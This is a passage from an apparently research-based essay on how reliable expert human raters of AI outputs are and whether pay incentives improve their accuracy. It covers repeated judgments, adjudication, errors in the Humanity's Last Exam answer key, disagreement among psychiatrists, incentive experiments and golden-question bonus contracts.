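The easiest of these checks is to show an expert the same pair again. Haldar and Hockenmaier call a judge's agreement with itself self-reliability. They note that researchers routinely report it in essay grading and clinical diagnostics, but that existing benchmarks for generated text don't include it for human raters. If a physicist changes their answer on 20 per cent of repeated pairs, at least 10 per cent of their judgments on those pairs must be wrong, because one of the two answers is wrong whenever they change.

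Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated items in PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings by ordinary users. They found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20 per cent), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions.

An expert can be consistent and still be wrong. A physicist who believes that two-fifths is the right fraction for every ball will choose solution B every time. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiments with model judges, making the AI model Qwen 3 perfectly consistent did not make it more accurate at judging whether summaries were faithful to the articles they summarised. With its random variation switched off, so that it always gave the same verdict, it scored 79.2 per cent against human labels. With the variation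 left on, a single run averaged 79.4 per cent and the majority verdict of three runs scored 80.6 per cent.

### What a third opinion settles

Only two physicians marked each of the remaining 3,600 questions in the German study. Their marks produced no majority for 2,770 of the 18,000 answers. The tenth physician then marked the questions containing those answers, without discussing them with anyone, which settled 2,537 of the answers (91.6 per cent).

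That figure is weak evidence of accuracy. When two people split over "correct" and "incorrect", a third person breaks the tie unless they abstain. If physicians err independently, the deciding vote is right only as often as any one physician's vote, and physicians are probably right less often than usual on answers that have already divided two of them. The third vote also doesn't explain why the first two physicians disagreed.

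Adjudication can be more useful if the third expert sees both arguments and can look things up. For the ball problem, an adjudicator could derive the moment of inertia and show the mistaken physicist where the two-fifths came from. This takes much more time than casting a vote, and it only works when there is something to derive or look up.

### Reading the reasons

Written reasons were more informative in an audit of cancer treatment recommendations. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked two oncologists to judge 50 invented lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug. The cases were modelled on those seen by a molecular tumour board, a meeting where specialists use a tumour's genetic changes to choose a treatment. The oncologists labelled each proposal "supported", "partially supported", "unsupported" or "insufficient information", and explained every choice. The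 researchers had picked 30 of the cases because AI systems disagreed about them, so the set was harder than usual.

Oncologist A matched all 50 of the study's reference labels and Oncologist B matched 34, so the two agreed on 68 per cent of cases (kappa 0.55). Their average accuracy against the reference labels was 84 per cent, the highest possible at that level of agreement. But a reader given only the agreement figure could not have known that all the mismatches were Oncologist B's.

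The reasons suggest that B rarely lacked knowledge. In seven of the 16 disputed cases, the file omitted facts such as earlier treatment or how well the patient could manage daily life. Oncologist A followed the study's definitions and chose "insufficient information", while B thought the genetic evidence was enough. In three more cases, they disagreed about whether an approved drug should count as supported when a better one might exist. In another two, they disagreed about whether a very frail patient's treatment needed further review or the particular drug was tolerable enough. B matched the reference on 19 of the 20 unsupported treatments but on only one of the ten cases with insufficient information.

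By the study's definitions, B made 16 mistakes. A's perfect score shows that another expert could apply those definitions, but not that they represent the best clinical practice. Ashrafi and colleagues deliberately left the disagreements unresolved. A developer could test whether criteria alone explained them by telling B that a missing treatment history rules out a "supported" label and then asking again. If B's labels changed to match A's, the problem would have been the instructions.

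### When the answer key is wrong

An expert who disagrees with the answer key is sometimes right. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe it as "at the frontier of human knowledge", which also makes its answers hard to check.

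The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, compared the exam's biology and chemistry answers with published research and judged about 29 per cent to be incorrect or misleading. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. Scale AI later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18 per cent.

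Errors on that scale would distort any measurement of expert accuracy. Suppose the answer key for a set of pairwise comparisons is wrong on 18 per cent of pairs, an expert is right on 90 per cent, and the two kinds of error are independent. The expert will match the key on about 76 per cent of pairs (0.90 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.18). Even an expert who was always right would score only 82 per cent.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, and AI models made eight attempts at each question to show where their answers differed from the answer key. A second group of experts then made the final decision. The audit passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. For the corrections, two expert teams worked separately, and a final reviewer then chose one team's version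 or combined the two.

The 1,143 answers were not necessarily all wrong, since many corrections concerned only the explanation or the notation. The auditors found that over 92 per cent of the mathematics questions that did not pass the first stage were valid, but 36.8 per cent of their answers were not, which suggests that wrong answer keys were a bigger problem than ambiguous questions. In engineering and the humanities, the auditors could not decide whether roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers were valid.

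One corrected question involved a technique in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the second model would accept a drafted word if the two models were identical. The original answer key put the rate below 1, because small numerical differences between computer operations could cause a few rejections. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, as the theory predicts. An engineer who chose the old answer might have understood the mathematics but been thinking of real machines, so it can be hard to tell a wrong key from an ambiguous question.

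On questions where the auditors had changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14 to 52 per cent. The models also became better at judging when they were right. The size of the increase is hard to interpret, because disagreement between AI models' answers and the key was one of the things that drew the auditors' attention to a question. However, Zhai and colleagues say that experts, not the models, made the final decisions.

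The exam's maintainers now correct it continually. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* announced the September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling, which incorporates checks by outside experts and feedback from users. Its stated purpose is to give researchers a test to use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point at which errors in the answer key prevent better models from scoring higher.

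### Three psychiatrists and no answer key

Some questions put to experts may have no single right answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and possible harm. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together.

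The experts still agreed poorly. Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and the researchers treated anything below 0.40 as poor. Scores diverged more on responses about suicide than on those about attention-deficit disorder.

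The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly the AI explained its limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.8. In an interview, C said that they gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

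Psychiatrist B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could settle the psychiatrists' differences, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a reasonable view of good care and further discussion might only produce conformity.

A developer could still settle the dispute about boundaries by deciding whether a response must include an explicit reminder, and anyone could then check responses against that rule. But the rule would be a policy choice that someone would have to defend, unlike the moment of inertia of a hollow ball, which is not a matter of choice. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores also amounts to choosing a policy, one that none of them holds.

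The low reliability is partly due to the use of scores. This version of the intraclass correlation counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If A gives two responses a 4 and a 5 while C gives them a 2 and a 3, their scores differ by two points but they prefer the same response, so a pairwise comparison would record agreement. A pairwise comparison would not help where C gave both responses a 2, because C would have to choose on some other basis. Measured reliability also falls when the responses are similar in quality, much as kappa falls when one label dominates.

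The psychiatrists scored each response only once, so nobody knows how much their own scores would have varied on a second rating. The interviews and C's very regular scoring are strong evidence that the psychiatrists judged boundaries by different criteria. The evidence is weaker for qualities such as correctness, where the intraclass correlation was also only 0.204 and some of the disagreement may have been ordinary error.

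### Noise around an answer, or answers made up on the spot?

Analyses of disagreement usually assume that each label is a slightly unreliable measurement of something real. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this. They examined 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had given the same exchange clearly different scores, and classed 25 as answers with no view behind them and another 14 as opinions formed on the spot. They based this largely on whether the content gave people anything to have a view about. But the widely varying scores for "Hello" could come from a careless rater as well as from one with no opinion.

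Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the charge of carelessness by noting that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. But someone can pass such a check and still rush other items. Their evidence also comes from non-experts, who mostly rated matters of value. They accept that disagreement is mainly random error when raters understand the criterion in the same way, have stable views, and answer through an interface that doesn't distort those views.

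For a task with a right answer, made-up labels can have the same effect as random noise. Suppose each of two experts knows the answer to 63 per cent of pairs and guesses the rest, and the gaps in their knowledge are unrelated. Each is right about 82 per cent of the time, and they agree on 70 per cent of pairs, as in the original calculation. More than a third of their labels are made up, but the guesses favour neither the right answer nor the wrong one.

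The dispute is therefore whether made-up labels lean the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues have some evidence that they do. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were, and the less consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. There was also no answer key to show whether the consistent raters were more accurate.

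A developer can test whether an expert favours whichever output comes first by showing the same pair again in reverse order. An expert with a real view should choose the same output again, while one who favours the first output will switch. An expert who is guessing will do each about half the time. Reversing the order cannot reveal a preference for length, because the longer output stays longer. Detecting that preference requires changing the outputs themselves, as Yang and colleagues did when they gave lawyers rewritten memos.

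## Does paying for accuracy make raters more accurate?

A bonus for correct answers gives raters a reason to try harder. It can also change who does the work, because people who expect to do well have more to gain from it. But extra effort helps only if it can lead the rater to the right answer. A $20 bonus for the right choice on the ball problem would probably get a physicist who had planned to skim to work through the algebra and notice the wrong fraction, but it would not help one who is sure that two-fifths is correct.

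In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay tended to help in judgment tasks where people worked harder in response and the extra effort improved their answers. Camerer and Hogarth compare effort to labour, and knowledge and methods to capital. Pay can increase effort within minutes, but useful knowledge and methods take days or years to build up.

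Hardly any research on this question has used experts. Most participants in the experiments below were students or online workers, and few compared two outputs. The results show when money improves judgment, but they are only indirect evidence of how much it would change an expert's choices.

### A bonus for checking facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a bonus on raters checking AI-written text. Each rater saw a question someone had asked Google's Gemini, the model's response, and one sentence from that response, then searched the web and decided whether the sentence was accurate. A typical example, from an answer about green lakes, was that nitrogen and phosphorus "act as fertilizers for algae", which is accurate. The researchers counted ratings of inaccurate, unsupported and disputed all as "inaccurate", and counted "can't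 confidently assess" as a mistake. The answer key was the majority verdict of three people specially trained in fact-checking.

The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Jain and colleagues had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Everyone earned an hourly rate. In the bonus version, raters earned an extra hour's pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80 per cent of them right.

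The researchers measured accuracy on the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was least sure of its verdict. Raters without a bonus were right 67.3 per cent of the time and a separate group with the bonus was right 68.9 per cent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Converting the paper's estimate into percentages gives a rough 95 per cent range for the bonus's effect, from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 8, so a useful improvement remains possible.

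On the sentences that the AI fact-checker had got wrong, accuracy was 61.4 per cent without a bonus and 67.1 per cent with one. People without a bonus found these sentences harder than the others, so Jain and colleagues suggest that the money helped on difficult items. The result only just reaches the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049) and is one of many comparisons in the appendix, so it may well be due to chance. Judging by the overall figures, accuracy on the other sentences fell from about 71 to 70 per cent.

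Raters with the bonus spent longer on each sentence, so the money seems to have affected their behaviour. The extra time may have helped little because raters without the bonus were already trying. The instructions told all raters why fact-checking mattered and asked them to put quality ahead of quantity. Two other groups could see material from the AI fact-checker as they worked, and the bonus did not raise their accuracy either.

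Practice may have mattered more than the bonus. Jain and colleagues later repeated the task with the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience. Without a bonus or any help, they were right on 74.1 per cent of the 280 sentences, almost seven percentage points more than the earlier group. The researchers did not assign practice at random, so part of the gain may reflect which raters came back.

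### How strong was the bonus?

A rater could earn the bonus, an extra hour's pay, only by scoring well above the average. The table gives the chance of earning it. These figures are an illustrative calculation, not a result from the study, and assume that a rater has the same chance of being right on every sentence.

| Rater's accuracy | Chance after 6 ratings | Chance after 14 ratings | Chance after 25 ratings |
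|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 36% | 11% | 12% |
| 72% | 46% | 20% | 26% |
| 80% | 66% | 45% | 62% |

Raters in this round averaged about 14 ratings an hour, and they needed to get 12 of 14 sentences right to reach 80 per cent. Improving from 67 to 72 per cent accuracy would raise a rater's chance of the bonus from 11 to 20 per cent. That improvement would be worth about 9 per cent of an hour's pay, or $1.10 to someone earning $12 an hour. At 25 ratings an hour, the pace in an earlier round, it would be worth about 14 per cent of an hour's pay.

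Raters who could reach 80 per cent accuracy had much more to gain. Their chance of earning the bonus after 14 ratings would rise from 11 to 45 per cent, an increase worth a third of an hour's pay. That is a fairly strong incentive, but the bonus was a weak one for raters who could improve only slightly. If few raters believed they could improve a lot, most had little reason to try.

The rule also favoured people who did fewer ratings. A rater with 67 per cent accuracy is three times as likely to get five out of six right as 12 out of 14, and raters lost no basic pay by slowing down because they were paid by the hour. The real chances were probably a little higher than those in the table, since raters also judged 331 sentences on which the AI was more confident, which people tended to find easier.

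### A month's income for a right answer

A much larger bonus might have worked. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested large bonuses with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, using problems that most people get wrong in predictable ways. The students first answered two questions with no bonus, then two of a different kind, one of which was picked at random to count for a bonus. A correct answer to that question earned about $1.30 in some sessions and about $130 in others. The larger bonus was more than the typical student's monthly income.

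The students offered the larger bonus spent 39 per cent longer on each question, but they did significantly better on only one type of problem. In one problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but most people are inclined to say 10. On problems like this, correct answers rose from 38 per cent with the smaller bonus to 48 per cent with the larger one.

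On a harder problem, students estimated the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. One per cent of the women screened have it, and the test detects 80 per cent of cancers but wrongly gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. The answer is about 7.8 per cent, because the many healthy women produce far more positive results than the few with cancer. On this and a similar problem about a car accident, about 11 per cent of students came close to the right answer when the bonus was $1.30 and about 8 per cent when it was $130, a difference well within the margin of error.

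Students who doubt the tempting answer about the ball can check it in seconds, because a 10-shilling ball means a 110-shilling bat and a total of 120, which is too high. But another two minutes of thought may not help a student who doesn't know how to combine the three percentages. Enke and colleagues conclude that such problems require "the right way of looking at the problem" more than effort. Among students with the same bonus, those who spent an extra minute were only about one percentage point more likely to answer correctly.

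The researchers also asked 45 experimental economists and other researchers, and 23 Harvard students, to predict the results. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by about a quarter and the large one by another quarter. Anyone designing a bonus for raters could easily be as optimistic.

Both kinds of difficulty can occur within a single job. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that broke the accounting rules, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

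Half of these workers could win £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10 per cent, but the offer did not improve accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best, or that the prize was too small or too hard to win. For an average worker, the prize was worth an expected 7.5 pence on a task that took about nine minutes. The experiment is good evidence that a small prize for a few winners does little to improve accuracy, but it doesn't show what a larger reward for every correct answer would do.

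### When trying harder works

Bonuses have improved accuracy in other tasks. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tested bonuses on four tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. They paid workers $0.50 per task and offered some of them another $1 for good work. In one task, workers proofread an article for 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had inserted. In another, they decided whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical.

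| Task | Link between time and quality without a bonus | Effect of the $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Each extra minute went with 0.42 more mistakes found | About 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Comparing pictures | Each extra minute went with 0.17 more correct answers | More correct answers |
| Transcribing handwriting | No significant link | No significant effect overall |
| Transcribing speech | No significant link | No significant effect |

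The handwriting was easy enough that workers without a bonus already got 95.2 per cent of the words right. Accuracy on the speech task was only 75.4 per cent, which left far more room for improvement. But the researchers had chosen speakers with heavy accents, and a bonus helps little when someone cannot make out a word after several attempts. For most words, about the same share of workers succeeded with the bonus as without it.

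Ho and colleagues call a task "effort-responsive" if workers can do better by trying harder. They recommend a pilot at flat pay to see whether people who spend longer produce better work. If they don't, a bonus is unlikely to help. The pilot is cheap but not conclusive, because the most skilled people may be fast and accurate, which would hide the benefit of extra time, and conscientious people may be slow and accurate for reasons other than the extra time.

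*JudgmentBench* allows a rough version of this check for expert comparisons. Its lawyers chose the intended output more often in their slower evaluations, which is weak evidence that a good bonus might have helped. Among Beck and colleagues' workers, time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated, but slower workers did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI.

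Mazes are an especially clear example of a task where more effort makes people more accurate. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), 114 people solved difficult mazes with help from an AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. Each person earned one cent per correct answer on half of the mazes and 50 cents on the other half. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents. Anyone can check a suggested exit by tracing the route, though doing so is tedious. Jain and colleagues' raters had no method that was guaranteed to work, and when they could see the AI's verdicts, the bonus did not stop them from relying on wrong ones.

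A small change in the task can alter the effect of pay, even when the material is the same. Camerer and Hogarth describe a 1992 experiment by Libby and Lipe in which people saw a list of 28 checks an accountant might look for in an audit. Some participants earned a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each item they remembered, with a $5 prize for each of the top five. When they had to recall the list, people with incentives remembered 12.0 items and the others 9.8. When they only had to recognise the items on a new list, the scores were closer, at 16.3 and 15.8.

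Extra effort can even make judgments worse. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people used students' grades to predict who would graduate with honours. They had a simple formula that was right 70 per cent of the time and were told it was hard to beat. Those without an incentive mostly followed the formula and were right 66 per cent of the time. Those paid 10 cents for each correct prediction relied more often on their own judgment and were right 63 per cent of the time. Experts may make the same mistake, since simple formulas have often predicted better than experts in medicine, law and graduate admissions.

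### How small is too small?

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave students 50 questions from an intelligence test and varied the reward for each correct answer. Students offered a larger reward did better than those offered a tiny one, but students offered the tiny reward did worse than those offered none. This may be because a trivial sum weakens people's pride in doing well or their interest in the task, though psychologists disagree.

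According to an analysis that Decision Science News quotes, the middle-ranked student got 24 answers right when each was worth a tenth of an Israeli shekel and 37 when each was worth a whole shekel. But scores varied just as much among students offered the same reward. At one shekel, the student a quarter of the way up the ranking got 28 right, and the one three-quarters of the way up got 41. A test-maker could therefore gain as much by choosing better students as by raising the reward.

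Small bonuses do not always lower accuracy. In Ho and colleagues' proofreading task, a five-cent bonus had little or no effect, but across all the amounts tried, people found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions with and without AI help, ran one pilot without a bonus and another with a small bonus for each correct answer. Average accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons, all on mathematics questions. The paper concludes that people tried slightly harder with the bonus, but the pilots were run separately, so other differences between them could have contributed.

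The bonus also has to reward something the rater can control. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) asked 192 people to choose between two answers to questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. People could question an AI model first, and half of them knew about a possible £6 bonus. They would earn it only if a model that imitated their way of asking questions improved its score by at least ten percentage points on 72 other questions. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on their accuracy, and nobody earned it. Choosing the right answer was not enough to earn the bonus, and participants had no obvious way to tell how to earn it.

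A more direct scheme rewards raters for choosing correctly on items whose answers the developer already knows, as in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025).

### Higher pay without a bonus

Developers can instead pay all raters more, regardless of which output they choose. In the proofreading experiment, an unconditional extra dollar improved the work about as much as the bonus, though workers were already doing the job when they learned of the extra dollar. The bonus was cheaper because many workers did not earn it. Total pay averaged $0.97 per worker with the bonus and $1.50 with the unconditional dollar. On the picture task, higher flat pay also raised accuracy, but the bonus raised it further.

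Ho and colleagues explain the effect of flat pay with a simple model. A worker chooses the level of quality, q, that gives the highest value of:

expected gain = (basic pay × chance of receiving it) + (bonus × chance of receiving it) − cost of effort

Both chances are the worker's own estimates, and both may depend on q. On Mechanical Turk, a customer can reject poor work and refuse to pay for it. A worker who fears rejection will take more care if the basic pay is higher, because they have more to lose. To test this, the researchers told some proofreaders that finding a single mistake would guarantee their basic pay. Among proofreaders offered no bonus, the guarantee reduced the number of mistakes found by about 1.5.

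Experts on hourly contracts are almost certain to be paid for the current hour, so a higher rate motivates them mainly by making future work more valuable. Like the threat of dismissal, it encourages accuracy only if the company is likely to notice mistakes.

Higher pay may also attract better workers. Ho and colleagues removed this effect from their picture experiment. They first paid workers five cents to sign up for messages about future jobs, then randomly assigned them to pay schemes and showed each worker only one version of the job, so that workers couldn't choose the version that paid most. This design isolates the effect of pay on effort, but a company hiring experts would also want to know which experts the higher rate attracts.

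For *Multimodal RewardBench*, a set of AI answers to questions about images, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) at Meta hired experts through the data company Surge AI at $250 an hour. The experts covered mathematics and 30 college subjects, and three people judged each example. On specialist questions, they found faulty reasoning in so many answers with a correct final result that the researchers discarded 40 per cent of those examples. The experts evidently checked the reasoning as well as the final result. But everyone earned the same rate, so the study can't show whether experts paid $100 an hour would have found fewer faults.

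GPQA's experts could earn bonuses, but no comparable group worked without bonuses, so the experts' accuracy does not show how much the money helped. The skilled non-experts scored low despite long searches, which shows that effort alone does not ensure accuracy.

Comparing the two projects would not help either, because they used different experts on different tasks, and Yasunaga and colleagues did not measure their experts against an independent answer key. A fair test would hold total pay steady while changing what the rater had to do to earn it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment by Stone and Ziebart in which some people earned rewards for performance and others received rewards at random. Those rewarded for performance examined more information, took longer and made more accurate choices. This suggests that accuracy depends partly on what people have to do to earn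 the money.

### Care without a bonus

Some people are careful because they care about the result. A 2023 study of debate had people argue for opposite answers while a judge decided which was right, much as a rater chooses between two outputs. Judges of human debates were right about 84 per cent of the time. Two of the study's authors also judged debates, and one later reported that they had made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged.

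That author reports that those 36 verdicts made up about a fifth of all the correct ones, which implies that the other judges were right about 81 per cent of the time. A judge with that accuracy would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting all 36 debates right, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The author attributed many of the other judges' errors to carelessness and guessed that more careful judges could reach at least 90 per cent.

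Care is not the only possible explanation. The two authors had helped design the study, so they probably knew how debaters tended to mislead judges and what honest arguments usually looked like. They may also have judged easier debates. The report came from one of the successful judges after the results were in, so it is a poor guide to what a typical judge could do. A bonus might make other judges as attentive, but it would not give them the same experience.

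Even so, the example helps explain why bonuses sometimes add little. Raters who already want to get the answer right have less effort left to add. Some of Beck and colleagues' workers sent messages that showed an interest in the task beyond the pay. Experts may care more about getting an answer right, since it reflects on their professional skill. Or they may find it tedious to compare AI outputs all day, in which case a bonus could increase their effort more.

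### The experiment on experts

No published study appears to have randomly assigned experts to different pay schemes for making pairwise comparisons. An experiment like this would need pairs with known answers, such as programs that pass or fail hidden tests. One group could earn a flat hourly rate, and another the same rate plus a worthwhile bonus for each correct choice. To separate effort from knowledge, some errors could be ones that any specialist would find by checking, and others could be ones that take unusual knowledge to find. A bonus that works by increasing effort should mainly help with the first kind.

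The number of comparisons needed to detect the bonus's effect depends on how large that effect is likely to be. If the bonus raised accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent, as in the earlier example of the ball problem, about 30 comparisons in each group would usually be enough. Detecting a rise from 67 to 72 per cent would take about 1,330 in each group, nearly as many as *JudgmentBench* contains in total.

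At the pace of the *JudgmentBench* lawyers, 2,660 comparisons would take about 84 hours and cost $8,400 to $12,600 at $100 to $150 an hour, before any bonuses. The cost could be several times higher, because one expert's judgments tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number from different people. The bonus group would probably also take longer. But a company that already buys expert comparisons could run much of the experiment by varying what it pays for them.

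## How can pay depend on accuracy when nobody has the answer yet?

A company usually has no answer key for the pairs it sends to experts, but it can still tie pay to accuracy indirectly. It can hide a few pairs with known answers among the rest, show an expert some pairs twice, or compare the expert's choices with other people's.

### A rater who sometimes flips a coin

Liu and colleagues describe a rater by η (eta), the probability that the rater judges an item carefully instead of picking an output at random. The rater chooses η, but the employer cannot observe it and sees only how the rater did on a sample of checked items.

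The checked items may be golden questions, which have known answers and sit unmarked among the ordinary pairs. Suppose a careful rater gets a golden question right 95 per cent of the time. A random pick is right half the time, so the rater's average score is:

score = 0.95η + 0.5(1 − η)

A rater who is always careful scores 95 per cent on average, and one who is careful half the time scores 72.5 per cent. Suppose a batch contains ten golden questions, and the employer pays a $5 bonus to anyone who gets at least nine right. The always-careful rater earns the bonus with probability 0.91 and the half-careful rater with probability 0.19. Being careful all the time rather than half the time therefore adds about $3.60 (0.72 × $5) to expected pay.

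If the extra care takes 20 minutes, the bonus pays less than $11 an hour for it, which is a weak incentive for almost any expert. A physicist who gets a fixed fee per batch and could earn $100 an hour elsewhere gives up $33 by taking those 20 minutes. For that physicist, the bonus would have to be about $46 to make full care pay better than half care, and about $74 to make it pay better than guessing on the whole batch, which saves 40 minutes and still wins the bonus about one time in a hundred. A smaller bonus would be enough under hourly pay, because the extra time is already paid for.

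More golden questions separate careful raters from careless ones more sharply:

| Share of items judged carefully | Average score | Chance of at least 9 right out of 10 | Chance of at least 90 right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 76% | 65% |
| 75% | 83.75% | 50% | 5% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 19% | Almost none |

The cost is that the rater spends paid time on 100 pairs that tell the employer nothing new about the outputs.

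### A pass mark or a payment for each answer

Liu and colleagues compare an all-or-nothing bonus, which they call a binary contract, with a linear contract, under which pay rises in proportion to the rater's score. In the example, the physicist gets 2.25 more of the ten golden questions right with full care than with half care, so each correct answer would have to earn about $14.80 to make up for the physicist's $33. Someone who guessed throughout would still collect about $74, so the employer would probably lower the base fee.

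A linear contract pays the same amount for each additional correct answer. With a pass mark, extra care raises a rater's expected pay only if it makes passing more likely. Suppose there are 100 golden questions and the pass mark is 85. A fully careful rater almost always passes, but one who guesses on a tenth of the items still passes about 97 per cent of the time, so guessing lowers the expected bonus by less than 3 per cent.

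A rater who knows the pass mark therefore has a reason to take less care, until failing becomes a real risk. To get full care, an employer has to set the mark just below the score that full care produces, and then some fully careful raters will fail through bad luck. With a mark of nine out of ten, 9 per cent of them fail.

Bad luck is expensive because most people prefer steady pay to a gamble with the same average, so they want higher average pay before they accept the gamble. Liu and colleagues measure this cost against an ideal employer who can see η directly and has no need to make pay depend on luck. The real employer's shortfall shrinks as the number of checks, n, grows:

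binary contract: shortfall proportional to 1 / √(I × n × log n)

linear contract: shortfall proportional to 1 / (I × n)

Here I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one check reveals about η. Going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the shortfall to a quarter under the linear contract, but only to about 42 per cent under the binary one. Liu and colleagues prove that no other kind of contract improves on the linear rate. These formulas hold for large n and omit constants, so we cannot use them to tell which contract is better with ten golden questions. For a rater who does not mind risk, the difference disappears, and a linear contract does as well as the ideal with a single check.

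The binary contract improves slowly because a rater who can vary η smoothly adapts to it. As the number of checks grows, luck matters less and the rater can safely move closer to the pass mark. In the model, the rater's margin above the mark shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), which leaves a chance of failing proportional to 1 / √(n log n). If raters could choose only between a few fixed levels of care, enough checks would tell those levels apart almost perfectly, and the shortfall would shrink exponentially.

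One drawback of a linear contract, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, is that it gives the employer less control over how much effort the rater makes. With a pass mark, the employer knows roughly how much effort to expect.

### Which questions make good checks?

The value of I depends heavily on the question:

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

The quantity c is twice the gap between a careful rater's accuracy and 50 per cent. When careful raters get a question right 95 per cent of the time, c is 0.9 and, if η is also 0.9, I is about 2.4. When they get it right only 60 per cent of the time, c is 0.2 and I is about 0.04, so the employer would need nearly 60 times as many checks to learn as much about the rater's effort.

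Golden questions should therefore have answers that a careful rater will almost certainly find. They should also look like ordinary pairs, because a rater who can recognise them can be careful only on those. The golden-question researchers suggest starting with the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. People can then remove any unsuitable ones. The researchers tested one such model on six preference datasets. In most of them, when they took the tenth of pairs on which the model was most confident, its choices matched the recorded labels over 90 per cent of the time. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, since a small set is easier to game.

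This method suits expert work less well because the pairs on which a model is most confident are likely to be easy. A physicist could skim them, get them all right, and still miss the wrong fraction in the ball problem. A more useful golden question would put a correct solution beside a copy with one planted error, as OpenAI's contractors did when they planted bugs in working code. A specialist would find the error by working through the solution but would have to guess after only skimming it.

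The same researchers tried golden questions on 90 non-experts recruited through Prolific. Each chose the safer of two AI responses for nine prompts, two of which were golden questions. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking golden questions. The other half saw the same two prompts with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both golden questions right.

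| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs if both golden questions were right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs if at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

People who passed the ordinary-looking golden questions were about 11 percentage points more accurate on the other pairs. Golden questions can therefore help an employer find the more accurate raters. The experiment does not show that the bonus made anyone more accurate, because the researchers offered it to all 90 participants.

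The experiment also doesn't show which kind of golden question works better. The gap was about four points wider for the ordinary-looking ones, but with 45 people in each group and seven scored pairs per person, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The right answers to the seven pairs were labels from an existing dataset, and the researchers had kept only pairs where a reward model strongly favoured the labelled choice, so expert comparisons would usually be harder.

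Two golden questions also make a weak test. Someone who guesses passes both a quarter of the time. By the earlier figures, a half-careful rater passes both 53 per cent of the time and a fully careful one 90 per cent. If the bonus is worth half the base payment, being fully careful rather than half-careful raises expected pay by about 19 per cent of the base payment.

### Asking the same rater twice

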